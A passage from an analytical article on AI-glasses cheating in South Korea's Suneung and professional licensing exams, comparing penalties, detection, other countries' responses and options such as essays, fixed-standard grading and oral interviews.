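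Real candidates also care about prosecution, shame and their own conscience, and few would do this calculation. But research on crime has generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A ban that ends at 29 may also feel remote to an 18-year-old focused on the coming exam.

The Korean cases point the same way. The TOEIC, the financial analyst exam and HRDK's exams all had bans of three to five years for cheating, yet people were caught with AI glasses in each. Even after a week of national alarm, HRDK recorded six violations among the 11,554 candidates for the security instructor exam, and the Hanyang arrest came almost two weeks after the prime minister announced the ten-year plan. These cases show that threats don't stop everyone, but they can't settle the matter, since nobody can count the people whom the threats kept honest.

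The top scorer got past the proctors but was found out months later, which should worry anyone tempted to copy him. Plans that make discovery after the exam more likely may therefore deter more than a longer ban. The prime minister has said that the authorities will analyse the suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that proctors recorded during the Suneung, and Lee wants them to work with AI companies to trace suspects. Cheaters would risk expulsion for as long as those records exist.

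The reward would mainly make people who cheated with help more likely to be caught, because a paid accomplice would have a good reason to inform on them. It would be less effective at exposing people who cheated alone. It could also encourage people to report any stranger who got a surprisingly good mark, and the authorities would have to investigate those reports.

Severe penalties can even make detection less likely. A proctor may hesitate to report a candidate for wearing odd glasses if the report could lead to a ten-year ban, which also gives the candidate more reason to sue. The bill would provide legal advice and representation for proctors who face complaints or lawsuits, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This provision has attracted less attention than the ban, but it may do more to get suspicious cases reported.

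### What other countries have done

Other countries offer Korea several ideas but no proven solution. The table compares five responses. The accounts of ACCA, a British-based accounting body, and of the Taiwanese and Romanian cases come from three machine-written OECD summaries of news coverage: *ACCA Ends Online Exams After Surge in AI-Powered Cheating*, *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Taiwan University Entrance Exam* and *AI-Enabled Devices Used in Attempted Cheating at Romanian National Exam*.

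| Exam | Response | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college entrance test | The College Board banned smart glasses from March 2026 | Effect unknown |
| ACCA accounting exams | ACCA ended remote exams from March 2026, with rare exceptions | Effect unknown |
| National Taiwan University's medical and dental entrance exam | Staff investigated a candidate's odd behaviour and overheating glasses | Score voided |
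| Romania's 2026 school-leaving exam | Police searched premises in several counties after attempts with camera glasses and other devices | Authorities stopped several attempts; outcome of the investigations unknown |
| China's national entrance exam | AI companies switched off photo-answering during the exam | Effect unknown |

The SAT ban resembles the rule the Suneung already had. A rule by itself doesn't keep the glasses out. *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a University of Auckland student took a pair into a test despite an explicit warning.

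ACCA's move from home exams to supervised rooms makes sense, because a candidate at home can put a second screen just out of the camera's view. It offers little to South Korea, where the Suneung and the tax accountant exam already take place in supervised rooms and the top scorer says he cheated in one.

The glasses in the Taiwanese case were discovered partly by luck, because they got hot. A cooler or better-insulated pair would be harder to notice. Rental markets for AI glasses have emerged in China and Japan, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Smart Glasses Enable Widespread Exam Cheating in China and Japan*, so candidates there don't need to buy a pair.

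The Chinese approach differs most from Korea's. It acts on the AI model, so proctors don't have to recognise anything and candidates don't have to be searched. It would probably stop many casual attempts with a phone in a toilet. It wouldn't stop someone who used a foreign service or ran a model on a computer at home, and everyone else loses the feature during the exam.

South Korea could ask companies to do the same for one day a year, but the leading models its candidates might use come from American companies, which would all have to agree. This would be harder to arrange for qualification exams, because HRDK runs them throughout the year and companies are unlikely to keep switching off a popular feature for a few thousand candidates at a time.

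A more selective version would have companies recognise and refuse questions from a particular exam while it was in progress. They would need either to know the questions beforehand, which creates a new risk of leaks, or to detect many people suddenly uploading the same unfamiliar page, which would miss a lone cheat.

### Should the exam change?

Some researchers think that all these measures protect an outdated form of assessment. Thomas Corbin of Deakin University told Times Higher Education that known cases were a small share of the total and had mostly come to light by chance. He said that glasses were only one form of the technology, and that exam-room security would not be worth its drawbacks, including the social harm of judging what people wear on their bodies. He argued that better ways to assess students had long existed.

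Corbin's argument is strongest for university courses. A lecturer who sees 30 students every week can set a project, watch it develop and ask each student to explain it. Times Higher Education reported that Jisun Jung of the University of Hong Kong also favoured more assessment during courses and more work in class, but warned that this remained difficult with large groups. The argument is weaker for the Suneung, which has to compare about 490,000 people who have never met the examiners, many of them competing for the same places.

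The case for keeping a common, supervised exam is that it suits that task. Everyone answers the same compulsory questions under the same time limits, and a machine can mark the answers without any information about the candidate's school or family. Cheating makes comparisons between candidates less reliable, but so would a replacement that was marked inconsistently.

#### Essay questions

The leading proposal for change came before the top scorer's confession. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) reports that the National Education Commission gave Lee a plan in August 2026 to consider essay and other written-response questions for the Suneung, and grades based on fixed standards instead of rankings. Essays may be worth introducing because they test how people reason and write, but they are a poor defence against AI. Moon Hyung-nam, president of the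 Korea AI Education Association, pointed out that generative AI can write essays and explain its answers, in addition to answering multiple-choice questions.

The smart glasses cases at Yonsei and the University of Seoul support Moon's view, as does the top scorer's account of cheating in the essay stage of the tax exam.

Song Ki-chang, chancellor of Sungsan Hyo University, told Jung that marking so many written answers by hand would be virtually impossible. That seems too strong. If each of 490,000 candidates wrote four answers, and two people each spent ten minutes on every answer, the marking would take about 650,000 hours. Roughly 8,000 people could do that in two 40-hour weeks. At 30,000 won an hour, it would cost nearly 20 billion won, or about 40,000 won per candidate. Finding 8,000 qualified markers would be difficult but probably possible, given that South Korea assigns 75,000 proctors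 for a day.

Consistent marking is the bigger problem. Suppose two candidates' essays deserve marks three points apart, and markers typically stray from the deserved mark by five points (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five). If one marker reads each essay, the weaker candidate scores higher about 34% of the time. Averaging two markers' scores for each essay reduces this to about 27%. Clear marking rules and narrower questions would reduce the error, but they would also make the essays more like the short, predictable questions that reformers want to replace.

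Errors in marking essays would affect far more people than the cheating found so far. Even if 600 candidates had cheated with AI in November, a hundred times the number of criminal complaints, that would have been about one candidate in 800, whereas every candidate would face some marking error. Switching to essays to prevent cheating could therefore make the ranking less fair overall, so the case for essays would need to rest on what they measure.

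AI marking would be cheaper and might be more consistent. Song objected that it would reward the most conventional answers and that pupils would learn to tailor their writing to the AI. The second concern is plausible, but pupils already train for multiple-choice questions, often for an extra year. AI could also act as a second marker, with a person settling any large disagreement. However, families might find it hard to accept losing a university place because of a model's judgement while the authorities were treating AI as the main threat to the exam.

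#### Fixed standards and university exams

Grades based on fixed standards would limit the harm from each case of cheating, because one false high mark couldn't lower anyone else's grade. But the share of top grades depends on how hard the exam is, as the jump in English in 2026 showed. Popular courses would also have many more applicants with identical grades and would need another way to choose between them.

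Another option is to turn the Suneung into a basic qualification and let universities choose among those who pass. Park Joo-ho, president of Daelim University, said reform should start by deciding whether the exam is for checking what pupils learned at school or for selecting university students. The purpose matters because a pass mark needs much less precision than a ranking. Someone who barely passed by cheating would also displace fewer people than someone who cheated to get a place on a medical course.

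The competition would then move to the universities' own exams. Education experts told Jung that expanding these exams may be one of the few realistic ways to address AI cheating, but the allegations against the Hanyang suspect, which cover three universities' exams, suggest otherwise. Private tutors could also sell preparation for each university's exam, and wealthier families could afford more of it.

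Giving school records more weight would have a similar problem, because these records depend partly on exams that teachers run in their own classrooms. The ministry's new rules for high school finals show that it expects AI cheating there too. Each school exam affects fewer people than the Suneung, but schools hold many more exams and have fewer staff and less equipment to supervise each one.

#### Licensing exams

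Oral and practical tests look more promising for professional licences. Wikitree reported that the government has begun discussing practical assessment for some national qualifications. An electrical engineer can wire a circuit in front of an examiner, and a tax accountant can explain how a client's house sale should be taxed.

Interviewing candidates for a professional license would also be manageable. If 700 people passed the written exam, giving each a half-hour interview with two examiners would take 700 examiner-hours. Giving every Suneung candidate one 20-minute interview would take about 330,000 examiner-hours and cover only a fraction of the subjects. The licensing interview would only need to establish whether the person was competent, so small differences between examiners would matter less than in a ranking.

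In an interview, an examiner may favour a confident speaker or a graduate of a familiar university, and a candidate who fails needs some way to appeal. Recording the interviews, using set questions and having a second examiner would help. Candidates could still wear an earphone, but they would have to listen to an answer while facing two examiners and then defend it if questioned.

Some exams could instead let everyone use AI. Tax accountants will presumably use it at work, and a test could give each candidate the same model on a supervised computer, along with a flawed tax return to correct. Smuggling in a similar model would then give no advantage. The test would need new questions, because the best models already get nearly full marks on many existing ones, and the marks would have to depend on what the candidate added. It would also not establish whether the candidate knows enough tax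 law to notice when the model is wrong, which matters for a licence. A short section without AI could test that, but it would still need proctors.
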